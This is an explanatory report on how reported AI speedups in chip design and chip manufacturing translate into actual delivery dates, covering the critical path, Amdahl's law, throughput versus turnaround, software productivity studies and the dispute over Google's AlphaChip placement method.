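# AI speedups in chip design and in chip manufacturing compared

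## From specification to chips in volume

A computer chip starts as a written specification and ends as thousands or millions of packaged parts. Design turns the specification into a layout, a geometric description of every layer of the chip. Manufacturing reproduces that layout on thin round slices of silicon called wafers, then cuts, tests and packages the chips. Some companies do both. Others, such as Nvidia and AMD, design chips and pay a foundry to make them. The largest foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

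Companies now use AI in both chip design and chip manufacturing, and they report large speedups. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) collects several of these figures. Synopsys, a leading maker of chip design software, reports producing checked design code up to 50 times faster in one workflow. Nvidia, TSMC and Synopsys report speedups of roughly 40 to 60 times in certain calculations that prepare a layout for the factory. Each figure covers only one task, and speeding up a task doesn't make the chips arrive sooner if another task was going to finish later anyway. Only time saved on the critical path, the longest chain of dependent tasks, brings delivery forward. (Circuit designers also use "critical path" for the slowest signal path on a chip.) So we need to ask both which stages AI shortens and whether the delivery date moves.

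### From architecture to tape-out

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) lists thirteen stages from the first plan to volume production. EDA, or electronic design automation, is the software engineers use to design, check and lay out chips. In practice the stages overlap considerably, and a problem in a late stage often sends engineers back to an early one.

In the first stage, planning, the company decides what the chip is for and sets targets for performance, power, area and cost. It must also choose a process node, which is a generation of manufacturing technology such as TSMC's N3 or N2. It makes this choice early because a design's building blocks are specific to one foundry and one node, so switching later is expensive. Architects then divide the chip into blocks, decide how much memory each gets and how wide the connections between them are, and simulate many combinations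 to find good ones, a process called design-space exploration. The result is a block diagram and a rough floor plan.

Engineers next write the register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes what the chip does in each clock cycle. They write only part of it from scratch. Wong and colleagues put the truly custom part at 20 to 30% in most large chips, and the rest comes from older designs and blocks licensed from other firms.

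Verification runs alongside this work to show, before anything is manufactured, that the design does what the specification requires. Engineers simulate the RTL on very large numbers of random but legal inputs and compare the outputs with a reference model. For some properties they use mathematical proof instead. Wong and colleagues estimate that verification takes up to 70% of project effort, depending on the design. When the tests have exercised everything on the team's list and no serious bug remains open, the team freezes the RTL and then allows only controlled bug fixes. While verification continues, software teams load the RTL onto emulators, which are large machines built from reprogrammable chips, and start booting an operating system months before real silicon exists.

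Physical design turns the frozen RTL into geometry. Software translates the code into a network of logic gates, places each gate on the chip, and routes the wires between them. Besides the RTL, this stage needs the process design kit (PDK), the package of rules and models that a foundry gives designers for one node. A PDK holds electrical models of the transistors, timing data for a library of ready-made gates, and thousands of rules about the width and spacing of shapes. Before signing off, engineers check the layout against those rules and confirm that every signal arrives on time and every part of the chip gets enough power. A timing failure at this point can force a change to the RTL, which delays the design by weeks.

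Tape-out usually means the moment when the design team hands the finished layout to the foundry. *Supply Chain Aware Computer Architecture* (Ning, Tziantzioulis and Wentzlaff, 2023), which models how long a chip takes to reach the market, uses "tapeout" for the whole stage from gate-level translation to sign-off. Its "tapeout time" therefore refers to weeks or months of engineering.

### Masks, wafers and packages

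The foundry cannot print the layout as drawn, because light blurs features this small. Software first alters the shapes to compensate, a calculation known as computational lithography. Mask makers then write the altered shapes onto masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer. A 28-nanometre chip may have 40 to 50 mask layers and a 5-nanometre chip about 100, according to the electronics trade association ECIA. A full set of masks for an advanced node costs tens of millions of dollars.

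Fabrication builds a chip layer by layer, repeating a cycle of depositing a material, exposing a pattern, etching, cleaning and measuring. A wafer can go through up to 1,400 steps, according to *Chipmakers Are Ramping Up Production to Address Semiconductor Shortage*, Yinug's 2021 explainer for the Semiconductor Industry Association. The steps run in series because each layer is built on the one before. EmbeddedRelated explains that wafers spend most of their time in the factory waiting, so a customer can pay to have a few of them finished sooner. These batches, called "hot lots", go to the front of each queue, which a factory cannot do for every batch. Wong and colleagues credit hot lots with cutting several weeks from the wait for first samples.

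One batch is about 25 wafers, and a commercial order runs to thousands. Ning and colleagues split the time for an order into three parts:

$$T_{\text{fab}} = T_{\text{queue}} + \frac{N_W}{\mu_W} + L_{\text{fab}}$$

Here $T_{\text{queue}}$ is the wait before the foundry starts, $N_W$ is the number of wafers in the order, $\mu_W$ is the rate at which the foundry turns out wafers on that node, and $L_{\text{fab}}$ is the time one batch takes from start to finish. In a made-up example, a customer orders 60,000 wafers, the foundry turns out 30,000 a month, each batch takes four months, and there is no queue. The first chips emerge after four months and the last after six. If the yield, the share of manufactured chips that work, is half what the customer expected, the same number of good chips needs 120,000 wafers. The first wafers still arrive after four months, but the last arrive after eight.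 Yield therefore affects when chips arrive in volume much more than when the first sample appears.

A packaging house then tests the dies (the individual chips on the wafer), cuts them apart, mounts the good ones on a base that connects them to a circuit board, and tests them again. Large processors now combine several dies in one package. AMD's MI455X, an AI processor, has 12 logic dies made on 2- and 3-nanometre nodes. Packaging cannot begin until every type of die has arrived, so Ning and colleagues use the slowest die's fabrication time as the fabrication time for the whole product. Finishing the design of one die early doesn't speed up the product if another die arrives later. Packaging lines also have queues. SEMI's *From Latency to Reaction* (2025), a market note from the association of chip equipment and materials suppliers, describes half-finished wafers piling up in front of CoWoS,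 TSMC's method for joining several dies side by side.

### First silicon, respins and qualification

The first chips back from the factory are labelled A0. Engineers mount them on test boards, try to start them, and look for behaviour that differs from the specification. Three activities begin at about this point, and Wang argues for treating them as distinct. Bring-up and characterisation establish whether the design works across voltages and temperatures and with real software, which exposes design faults that affect every copy. Production test checks each manufactured unit for defects, such as one caused by a speck of dust, that affect only that unit, and it continues for as long as the chip is in production. Qualification establishes whether the chip will last.

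According to Wong and colleagues, A0 silicon rarely goes into production. When engineers find a fault during bring-up that firmware cannot work around, they make a respin, a corrected version that needs new masks. Each manufactured version is called a stepping. A minor stepping, from A0 to A1, usually changes a few of the metal wiring layers. A major one, from A0 to B0, goes back through design, verification and layout and usually needs a full new mask set. Either way, the factory has to process new wafers, so a single bug missed in verification can add months to the schedule.

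Qualification includes running chips at high temperature for long periods to expose early failures. Wong and colleagues report that this usually takes 72 to 168 hours, and up to 1,000 hours (about six weeks) for aerospace and automotive parts. Faster software does not shorten these tests, because the chips have to run for the full period.

### The production ramp

Once a stepping qualifies, the factory starts the ramp, the increase from the first production wafers to full output. During the ramp, the factory has to raise both the number of wafers it can start each month and the share of chips on each wafer that work. Engineers raise the share of working chips through yield learning, in which they find out why chips fail, change the process or the design to remove the cause, and run more wafers to see whether the change helped. Each round needs wafers to pass through at least part of the factory,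 so the speed of yield learning depends on how fast the factory processes wafers.

An announcement of "volume production" can precede real volume by a year, as TSMC's N2 node shows. Volume production of N2 began in the fourth quarter of 2025. The market research firm TrendForce put output at 30,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of that year and expected capacity of nearly 100,000 by the end of 2026. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026), a report on the company's October earnings call, puts N2 at still only 8% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, against 33% for the older N3. TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, described N2's yield as good, and the company was still adding capacity, so poor yield does not explain the gap. Early output does weigh on profits, however. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes a fall in TSMC's gross margin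 to rising 2-nanometre shipments.

### How long it takes

*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) gives the broadest estimate, saying that a new leading-edge design takes 18 to 36 months to bring to market, with hundreds of engineers and a cost well over $400 million. The paper presents this as common knowledge, not as a measurement. Krishna, Krishna and Chin work at Verkor, which is building an AI agent that designs chips and has an interest in the estimate being high. The estimate is loosely in line with other descriptions, such as Wong and colleagues' account of a multi-year relay.

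| Span | Duration | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a leading-edge design to market | 18 to 36 months | Krishna and colleagues, 2026 |
| Tape-out to first silicon | 8 to 12 weeks | Wong and colleagues, 2026 |
| Wafer fabrication | 3 to 4 months | Wong and colleagues, 2026 |
| Wafer fabrication, average | about 12 weeks | Yinug, 2021 |
| Wafer fabrication, advanced processes | 14 to 20 weeks | Yinug, 2021 |
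| Assembly, test and packaging | up to about 6 weeks | Yinug, 2021 |
| Perfecting the process, raising yield and volume | about 24 weeks | Yinug, 2021 |

Some of these rows are inconsistent. Tape-out to first silicon includes mask making as well as fabrication, so it should take longer than fabrication alone, yet Wong and colleagues give it the smaller number. For an advanced node, their three to four months is the safer figure because it overlaps with Yinug's range.

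According to Yinug, a customer may wait up to 26 weeks between order and delivery, with 20 weeks in the factory and 6 in packaging. This total excludes the 24 weeks for perfecting the process, so it applies to a repeat order for a chip that the factory already makes well. A new product can take considerably longer to reach volume.

Yinug's figures are five years old, and factories have probably slowed since. SEMI calculates that the average time a wafer spends in the factory has grown by 14.8% a year since 2020, which it attributes to more complex processes, more densely packed equipment and tighter quality control. At that rate, 12 weeks in 2020 would have doubled to about 24 by 2025. That is hard to reconcile with the three to four months that Wong and colleagues report for 2026, so SEMI's rate may be too high. Before N3 reached volume production, SemiAnalysis put N5 at about three months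 and expected N3 to take much longer. Ning and colleagues assume 20 weeks for a 5-nanometre process. Three to five months is a reasonable working range for an advanced node, and outsiders can't be much more precise because foundries keep the real numbers secret.

One pass through the factory and packaging takes 26 weeks of the 18 to 36 months total. The other 12 to 30 months go to design, verification, bring-up and any extra passes. Design is the larger part of the schedule, so for some chips faster design is the obvious way to get them sooner.

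### Established nodes and new nodes

When a chip is designed for a node already in production, the PDK is final and suppliers have tested their licensed blocks on the process. The factory has also spent a year or more finding out what ruins chips made on it, with earlier customers bearing the cost. The remaining unknowns are mostly in the new chip itself, so design is on the critical path. If the designers finish a month early, they can tape out a month early, and the chips can arrive a month early too, as long as the foundry has room for the wafers and the other parts of the package are ready.

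When a chip is among the first products on a node still in development, however, the process design kit (PDK) and the process mature together. Wong and colleagues describe the usual progression. Versions 0.1 and 0.3 of the PDK are based on simulation alone, and only a few favoured customers see them. Version 0.5 adds data from early test wafers; ordinary customers get access, and serious design usually begins. Version 0.9 covers the full range of operating conditions, and production tape-outs use version 1.0. Between versions the foundry tightens its design rules as it learns from real wafers, so a layout that meets the rules may violate them a few months later.

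For Intel's 18A node, early customers had version 0.3 of the design kit in September 2022, and foundry customers received version 1.0 in July 2024, 22 months later. Intel launched its own first 18A processors, Panther Lake, 18 months after that, in January 2026. The 18-month interval is only a rough guide, since Intel's own designers may not have worked to the dates it gave outside customers.

A process may still be unfinished when its kit is ready. Foundries usually run a period of risk production, making wafers for customers before the process is fully proven, and SemiAnalysis dates its start to about a year before high volume. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports that TSMC plans to follow this pattern with A14, its next major node, with risk production in 2027 and volume production in 2028, and that more customers have joined A14's development than had joined N2's at the same stage.

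If an AI tool cuts three months from the layout of an A14 chip, the chip may not arrive any sooner, because the team cannot tape out for production before the final kit exists or get volume from a factory that is not yet producing it. The team can instead start later, explore more alternatives, or send an extra test chip through the factory, and any of these may be worth having. On an N3 chip, the same saving might bring delivery forward by the full three months. Some products face both situations. The MI455X, for example, combines 2- and 3-nanometre dies, so its package cannot be assembled until the last die arrives.

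## What a reported speedup measures

Few announcements of AI speedups give the calendar time saved, such as three months cut from a layout. "Ten times faster" can refer to a computer's running time, the hours engineers spend, the time a stage takes from start to finish, the amount a team or factory turns out each month, or the delivery date. A gain in one of these often doesn't produce a gain in the others. Even a single source can mix different measures. McKinsey's *Revolutionizing semiconductor fab operations with AI* lists, among the typical effects of AI in a chip factory, 20% higher labour productivity, 3 to 5% higher equipment throughput, and about 15 hours less downtime each time a machine fails. Converting any of these figures into a delivery date would require much more information about the factory.

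### Five quantities with one name

Running time is how long a computer takes to finish one task, such as a simulation or the first draft of a module's code. Engineer hours are the time people spend working, including writing the request, reading the output and repairing it. Running time can fall when working hours do not, as happened in software. By early 2025, language models could draft code in seconds that a programmer would need much longer to type. Yet the AI evaluation group METR (2026) reports that in its experiment from that period, AI tools made developers' tasks take 19% longer, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39%. METR believes that developers had become faster with AI by early 2026 but has only weak evidence of how much, partly because its time records are unreliable for people who run several AI agents at once. Anyone measuring chip engineers' hours will have the same problem.

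Turnaround is the elapsed time from the start of a stage to a result that someone accepts, including all the waiting. It can lengthen even as engineer hours fall. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026 each active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many code changes a month as in early 2025 while working only about one extra day a month, so the working time behind each change had roughly halved. But AI-written changes took about 22% longer from first saved version to final decision than other changes of similar size by the same person in the same month. This correlation doesn't show that AI caused the delay, since AI may have written the harder changes.

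In a chip factory, a wafer's turnaround time is called its cycle time. *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (2026) divides it into processing, waiting and transport. A machine that processes wafers faster reduces only the processing part, and the wafers may then wait longer for the next machine.

Throughput is the amount a factory or team completes in a given period. Turnaround can improve even if throughput doesn't. McKinsey's *The power of digital* reports that some factories cut the number of unfinished wafers on the floor by 25% over a year while monthly shipments held steady. By Little's law, a standard result in queueing theory, the average time a wafer spends in a factory equals the number of unfinished wafers divided by the number finished per month. If a factory has 120,000 wafers in progress and finishes 30,000 a month,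 each wafer spends an average of four months there. Cutting the number in progress to 90,000 reduces that to three months, while the factory still finishes 30,000 a month.

Customers care about calendar time to delivery, which higher throughput may hardly affect. In the earlier example, a customer orders 60,000 wafers from a factory that produces 30,000 a month and needs four months for each batch. If output rises by 5%, the top of McKinsey's range, the last wafers arrive about three days sooner, but the first arrive no sooner. Even that saving depends on the faster machines having been the bottleneck. McKinsey warns that managers often rely on old beliefs about which machines are the bottleneck, and that starting more wafers once the line is saturated only lengthens cycle time.

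### Adding up the stages

The simplest way to get from stage speedups to a calendar figure is to assume that the stages run one after another. Wang does this with the formula

$$R = h + \sum_i \frac{w_i}{s_i}$$

where $R$ is the new project time as a fraction of the old, $w_i$ is the share of the original time that stage $i$ took, $s_i$ is how many times faster that stage becomes, and $h$ is any time the new way of working adds, again as a fraction of the old total. The whole project becomes $1/R$ times faster. Wang applies the formula to an ASIC, a chip designed for one particular use, from specification to a qualified die. The central scenario works out as follows.

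| Stage | Share of original time | Speedup | New time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and RTL | 0.15 | 4 | 0.038 |
| Verification and debugging | 0.35 | 2 | 0.175 |
| Integration and physical checks | 0.20 | 1.25 | 0.160 |
| Fabrication, assembly and production test | 0.20 | 1.03 | 0.194 |
| Characterisation and qualification | 0.10 | 1.20 | 0.083 |
| Added overhead | | | 0.030 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.680 |

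So $R$ is 0.68 and the project is 1.47 times faster. This saves 32% of the calendar time, or 7.7 months on a 24-month project. Readers of a press release can easily mistake a 1.47 times speedup for a 47% saving.

Wang chose these hypothetical shares and speedups to show how the overall speedup depends on them, and did not fit them to industry data. More cautious speedups give an overall speedup of 1.16 times, and more hopeful ones give 2.00 times. The manufacturing share is at least plausible, since 20% of 24 months is 4.8 months, about as long as one pass through an advanced factory and a packaging house takes. That leaves no time for a respin, though, which many projects need.

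The table also shows why a stage's share of the time matters as much as its speedup. Verification gets half the speedup of specification and RTL but saves more time, 4.2 of the project's 24 months compared with 2.7. The 1.03-fold speedup in manufacturing saves about four days. If AI made specification and RTL 50 times faster but changed nothing else, the whole project would be only 1.17 times faster.

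The stages after tape-out also limit how much faster design can speed up a project. At Wang's shares, if the three stages before tape-out took no time and the overhead were zero, fabrication, assembly, test and qualification would still take 30% of the original time. The project would be at most $1/0.30$, or 3.3, times faster, so a 24-month project would still take a little over seven months. Any further speedup would require faster manufacturing. Computer scientists know this limit as Amdahl's law, which they first used to work out how much a program gains from running parts of it in parallel. Krishna and colleagues give it as the reason that their chip-designing agent has to cover every step up to tape-out, since any step left to people would come to dominate the schedule.

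Gains shrink in much this way in software development. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub as they took up successive generations of AI coding tools. With all the tools combined, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and saved 180% more sets of changes, but they worked on only 50% more projects and finished only 30% more releases. The pattern fits a model in which AI output and human effort are poor substitutes, so the human work of reviewing and releasing software limits the gains from producing more code. These figures measure output rather than delivery dates, and chips may differ from software, but they are based on observed data, unlike Wang's scenarios.

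### When stages overlap

The stages of a chip project overlap, so adding up the length of every task counts the overlapping months twice. Wang points out that faster code generation may not change the finishing date if the code would have been ready before a scheduled review anyway. A team can also finish earlier by overlapping two tasks, without speeding up either of them.

The duration of a real project has to be calculated from its critical path rather than by adding up the times of all its tasks. A task off that path can slip by some amount of time before it delays the finishing date. *Ten Best Practices*, scheduling guidance from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), calls that amount float.

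Imagine a chip with two new blocks, a processor core and a memory controller, which separate teams design at the same time. The core takes ten months and the controller six. The company can tape out only when both are ready, and masks, fabrication and packaging then take five months. If $A$ and $B$ are the times for the two blocks and $C$ is the time after tape-out, delivery comes after

$$T = \max(A, B) + C$$

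| Change | Core | Controller | Tape-out | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | 6 months | month 10 | month 15 |
| Controller takes half the time | 10 months | 3 months | month 10 | month 15 |
| Core takes half the time | 5 months | 6 months | month 6 | month 11 |
| Both take half the time | 5 months | 3 months | month 5 | month 10 |

Halving the controller's design time does not bring delivery forward. The serial formula would give a saving of three months, because it treats the project's 21 months of work as sequential. Halving the core's design time removes five months of work but brings delivery forward by only four, because the controller then finishes last. Speeding up the core alone can't bring delivery forward by more than the controller's four months of float.

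A real schedule is less certain than this, and saving time on a task off the critical path can still have some value. GAO's *Critical Path Management* advises watching tasks with little float, and notes that once managers account for risk, the path most likely to delay a programme may not be the longest one in the plan. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the controller runs into problems and takes 12 months. Tape-out would then slip by two months, so the expected delay is about 12 days. A tool that halved the controller's design time even in the bad case would remove that risk, but would not change the planned date.

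Published speedups are hard for outsiders to interpret because whether a faster tool saved four months or none depends on the other tasks in the project, and companies seldom publish their schedules in that detail.

### Where the saved time goes

A team can also save time on the critical path and use it to improve the design instead of delivering sooner. Suppose engineers have eight weeks for four attempts at a layout, each taking two weeks. A tool that halves the time per attempt lets them finish in four weeks, or make eight attempts in the original eight weeks. If they make eight attempts, they finish no sooner, but the best of eight layouts may be better than the best of four. The result could be a chip that is smaller or uses less power, which a company might reasonably prefer to getting a chip earlier.

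Economists meet a similar problem when people buy more of a good because its price has fallen. In a note on AI and productivity, METR (2026) describes an engineer who writes four documents and makes four code changes in an eight-hour day, each taking an hour. AI halves the time for a code change, so the same work now takes six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. But if the engineer keeps working eight hours, still writing four documents but now making eight code changes, that work would have taken 12 hours without AI, a gain of 50%. Under some simplifying assumptions, the true gain in value lies between the two.

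The gap widens as the speedup grows. In a hypothetical example from METR, code changes that took five hours each now take one, and the gain is 67% on the old mix of work, 200% on the new mix, and 124% in value. People's own estimates show a similar gap. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents reported a median change in speed of 3 times, but a change in the value of their work of only 1.4 to 2 times. A chip company that counts hundreds of layouts it would never have tried by hand will likewise report a very large speedup, much of it on work that was worth little.

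Using the saved time for more verification is a special case, because it can still bring delivery forward. Wang writes the expected delivery time as the time for a first pass plus, for each possible setback, its probability multiplied by the delay it would cause. If a respin would add six months, a month of extra checking shortens the expected delivery time when it lowers the probability of a respin by more than about 17 percentage points. A design team can therefore look slower at tape-out even though it may have working chips sooner.

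Faster generation can also make delivery later, by producing more designs than the checking stage can handle. Wang expresses the condition for keeping up as

$$\rho = \frac{\lambda q\,\mathbb{E}[C]}{m} < 1$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of candidate designs produced per day, $q$ is the fraction sent for full checking, $\mathbb{E}[C]$ is the average number of days one check occupies a machine, and $m$ is the number of machines. Say that a team has ten machines and each check takes half a day, so it can check 20 designs a day. If engineers submit 16 a day, $\rho$ is 0.8 and the team keeps up. If AI doubles that to 32, $\rho$ is 1.6 and the backlog grows by 12 designs every day. After ten days, 120 designs are waiting, and a new one has to wait six days for its turn. A quick filter that rejects half the candidates would bring $\rho$ back to 0.8, provided that it rejects the right half and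 the survivors still go through the full check.

Something close to this happened at the company that He and colleagues studied. The number of code changes rose 3.1 times while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company coped mainly by automating review. The share of changes that got an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Engineers did not undo changes more often than before, which is reassuring, but that measure misses many kinds of defect.

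Chip designers report the same shift. *CHIA* (2026), which describes an open-source framework for designing hardware with AI agents, reports that once agents can quickly turn an idea into a first implementation, evaluating and verifying it takes most of the time. Running more checks in parallel helps only up to a point, so the framework's developers call for faster simulators, shorter test programs that still represent real use, and quicker ways to estimate a chip's power, speed and area. Chip teams also have less freedom than a software company to relax their checks, because a missed bug can mean a respin.

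## AI in placement and design-space exploration

Placement is the step of physical design that determines where each component of a chip goes. In 2020 Google researchers reported that an AI system could do part of this job in under six hours instead of several weeks, but other chip-design researchers have disputed the result since. Engineers also run the whole layout process, including placement, many times with different settings and keep the best result. Commercial tools such as Synopsys's DSO.ai and Cadence's Cerebrus automate this search.

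### The placement problem

Designers split a large chip into blocks and place each block's components separately. A block can contain a few hundred macros, which are large ready-made parts such as memories, and millions of standard cells, which are small logic gates. A file called the netlist lists which components must be wired together. The placer must fit everything into a fixed rectangle without overlaps while balancing wire length, congestion, density and timing.

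Long wires slow signals down and waste power. The wires don't exist yet at this point, so placers estimate the length of each net from the smallest rectangle that encloses its connection points:

$$\text{HPWL} = (\max_b x_b - \min_b x_b) + (\max_b y_b - \min_b y_b)$$

HPWL stands for half-perimeter wirelength, and $x_b$ and $y_b$ are the coordinates of connection point $b$. A net with points at (0, 0), (30, 10) and (20, 40) micrometres has an HPWL of 30 + 40 = 70 micrometres.

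Congestion is the wiring space a region needs relative to the space it has. Where congestion is too high, wires take detours or the routing software cannot finish. Density is the share of a region's area that components fill. Timing depends on whether every signal arrives within the clock cycle. Engineers track the worst shortfall (worst negative slack) and the sum of all shortfalls (total negative slack). The aims conflict because packing components tightly shortens the wires but raises congestion.

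Measuring the quality of a placement accurately requires a full run of commercial design software. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2020), which introduced Google's method, reports that this takes many hours and sometimes more than a day. Automatic placers therefore optimise a quick estimate, known as a proxy, that is intended to predict how good the chip will be.

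Engineers had two main kinds of automatic placer before Google's. Simulated annealing starts from a rough layout and makes random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps changes that improve the layout. To avoid settling too early on a mediocre layout, it also keeps some changes that make it worse, with a probability that falls as the run goes on. Analytical placers treat all the positions as continuous variables and use calculus to shift every component a little at a time.

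### Google's reinforcement-learning method

In reinforcement learning, a program makes a series of choices, receives a score, and adjusts itself to make choices that lead to high scores more likely. Mirhoseini and colleagues used it to place macros on a chip. *Nature* published their method in 2021, and Google later named it AlphaChip.

The software first groups the millions of standard cells into a few thousand clusters and divides the block into a grid, on average about 30 rows by 30 columns. It then places the macros one at a time, largest first. At each step, the neural network receives the netlist, the macros placed so far, the next macro, and a map of the grid squares where that macro would fit, and it chooses a square. For 100 macros and 900 squares, there are about $10^{295}$ possible sequences of choices, ignoring overlaps, so no computer could try them all.

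After the last macro, a simpler program places the clusters by treating nets as springs that pull connected parts together. Only then does the network receive a reward:

$$R = -\text{wire length} - \lambda \times \text{congestion}, \qquad \text{density} \le 0.6$$

The weight $\lambda$ is 0.01, and congestion is the average over the most congested tenth of the grid squares. The reward is zero at every earlier step, so the network has to learn from one final number which of its many choices were good. The reward does not include timing, and Google relied on the fact that shorter wires tend to improve it.

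Mirhoseini and colleagues pre-trained the network on 20 blocks from Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), an AI chip. The pre-trained network can place a new block in less than a second, and a few hours of fine-tuning, or further training on that block, improve the result. On five TPU blocks outside the pre-training set, the whole run took three to six hours. The researchers judged the layouts as good as or better than those a human team had worked on for several weeks.

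The "weeks to hours" speedup is relative to people, since other software also finished in hours. RePlAce, an academic analytical placer, took 1 to 3.5 hours, but three of its five layouts had timing or congestion too poor to use. Google claimed better layouts than RePlAce's but did not claim to run faster. Simulated annealing took 18 hours and produced wires 14.4% longer than Google's.

CHIPS Alliance's *How Google is Applying Machine Learning to Macro Placement*, an account of a Google talk, reports that machine learning took 24 hours to place macros for the TPU v4, compared with six to eight weeks for an engineer. That is 42 to 56 times faster in elapsed time. The wires were also 3% shorter, but the layout broke 23 more of the foundry's design rules, and those violations then have to be fixed.

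Six to eight weeks is roughly 4 to 10% of the 18 to 36 months that Krishna and colleagues give for a leading-edge design. If placement took no time, the project would be at most 1.11 times as fast. Even that speedup requires placement to be on the critical path, and teams can place a chip's dozens of blocks in parallel while verification continues. None of these accounts reports a change in a TPU's tape-out date.

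### The dispute over AlphaChip

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) at the University of California San Diego ran the best-known outside test of Google's placement method. In the first version of the study, they found that simulated annealing and a commercial placer from Cadence both beat it. In *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, Markov (2024) combined that test with an unpublished one by a second team at Google and concluded that Google's *Nature* paper had not improved on existing tools.

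Markov objected that the six-hour figure leaves out pre-training, and that the paper never specifies what the "days or weeks" of human work included. They might have included changes to the design itself, or idle time. He also argued that Google had compared its method with a weak version of simulated annealing and had run RePlAce on clustered netlists, a use its developers did not intend.

The pre-training objection matters less when comparing Google's method with people than when comparing it with other software. Google's pre-training took 48 hours. Spread over just five blocks, that adds under ten hours to each, which is still far less than the several weeks people take. But it adds a lot if a rival program finishes in minutes.

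Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied that the San Diego team had not tested the published method. They said the team had skipped pre-training, used 26 programs instead of 512 to collect training experience, used 8 graphics processors (GPUs) instead of 16, and stopped some training runs too early. The team had also used 45- and 12-nanometre designs, while Google's were below 7 nanometres. On Ariane, a public processor core, a network without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach the result a pre-trained one reached in six.

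Google researchers also reported a blind test from May 2020 on 20 TPU blocks. The engineer responsible for each block ranked unlabelled layouts, and seven experts reviewed the rankings. Google's method beat one leading commercial placer 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another 15 to 1, with 4 ties. This test is the strongest evidence for Google's method, but outsiders cannot repeat it because the blocks are secret and the software licences forbid Google to publish such comparisons.

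Google has also used the layouts in real chips, with 10 in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium, the next generation. Markov suggested that a company may use its own inferior tool on blocks that don't limit the chip's speed. Goldie and colleagues answered that the TPU team could not take such risks and had needed a long time to trust the method. Production use shows that the layouts were good enough to manufacture, but not what another placer would have achieved on the same blocks.

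Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and had co-written the second Google team's critique. Cheng and Kahng helped create RePlAce. Goldie and Mirhoseini were defending their own invention. Markov also alleged misconduct, which Goldie and Mirhoseini deny. *Nature* investigated, and in September 2024 it published an addendum that, according to Goldie and colleagues, upheld the work.

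The San Diego team then repeated its experiments to address the objections and reported the results in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a journal accepted in December 2025. The new experiments used the pre-trained network that Google had released in August 2024, several 7-nanometre designs, 256 experience collectors and twice the recommended number of training rounds. The results for BlackParrot, a public four-core processor, on a 45-nanometre process show how much the methods' performance can differ.

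| Method | Running time | CPU-hours | Total wire | Total timing shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 64 hours | 21,507 | 33.2 m | 1,487 ns |
| Simulated annealing | 11.2 hours | 896 | 28.9 m | 3,013 ns |
| RePlAce | 19 minutes | 0.31 | 26.9 m | 868 ns |
| Cadence's placer | 20 minutes | 2.6 | 23.1 m | 356 ns |
| Human expert | under 12 hours | not given | 25.9 m | 322 ns |

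The CPU-hours count each GPU as ten processors. In this comparison, AlphaChip was nearly 200 times slower than Cadence's placer and produced a worse layout. The team estimated that AlphaChip would run about 2.6 times faster on Google's computers, but Cadence's placer would still be about 75 times faster than AlphaChip.

Across nine combinations of design and process, annealing gave shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven, but AlphaChip had the smaller timing shortfall in more than half. Cadence's placer had the shortest wires of any method in eight of the nine. The human experts finished each design in under 12 hours, compared with several weeks at Google. The jobs differ, since Google's production team kept refining its layouts with feedback from commercial tools, but the gap shows how much the reported speedup depends on what the human baseline includes.

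The evidence on pre-training is mixed. Cheng and colleagues found that it barely changed training time on Ariane, whereas Google reported an eightfold saving. On a larger design with 532 macros, however, training from scratch failed, but the pre-trained network succeeded after 189 hours. Simulated annealing produced a better result on the same design in ten hours.

Another problem is that more training on AlphaChip's proxy may do little for timing. Cheng and colleagues took 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane and compared their ranking by proxy score with their ranking after full routing. On a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, the correlation was 0.40 for wire length but only 0.05 for the worst timing shortfall. Goldie and colleagues had responded to a similar finding by arguing that weak proxies are normal in machine learning. Language models, for instance, become useful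 by learning to predict the next word. That is a fair defence of proxies in general, but training on this one still has to produce better chips than the alternatives do.

As of late 2026, the public evidence goes against the claim that AlphaChip is a faster or better general-purpose placer. It may still work well on TPU blocks, which resemble its training data, and the San Diego tests left out a newer version that handles standard cells differently. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful outside reproduction of the *Nature* results. Research on the approach continues. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticises AlphaChip for needing too many training examples and favours learning the reward from expert layouts.

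Investors are more confident. Goldie and Mirhoseini's company, Ricursive Intelligence, had raised $335 million at a $4 billion valuation by January 2026, according to Peddie's *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design*. The company aims to cut chip design from years to weeks. Sequoia Capital, one of its investors, credits AlphaChip with reducing floor planning "from months to hours" on the podcast page *How Ricursive Intelligence's Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*. The original paper gave a shorter baseline of several weeks.

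### Analytical placement on GPUs

A less controversial speedup came from running an existing method on different hardware. Analytical placers such as RePlAce minimise a function of roughly this form:

$$\min_{x,y} \; W(x,y) + \lambda D(x,y)$$

$W$ is a smooth approximation of total wire length, $D$ is a penalty for crowding, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. RePlAce computes $D$ as if the components were electric charges that repel one another. At each step, it calculates which small movement of each component would lower $W + \lambda D$ fastest, then moves all the components.

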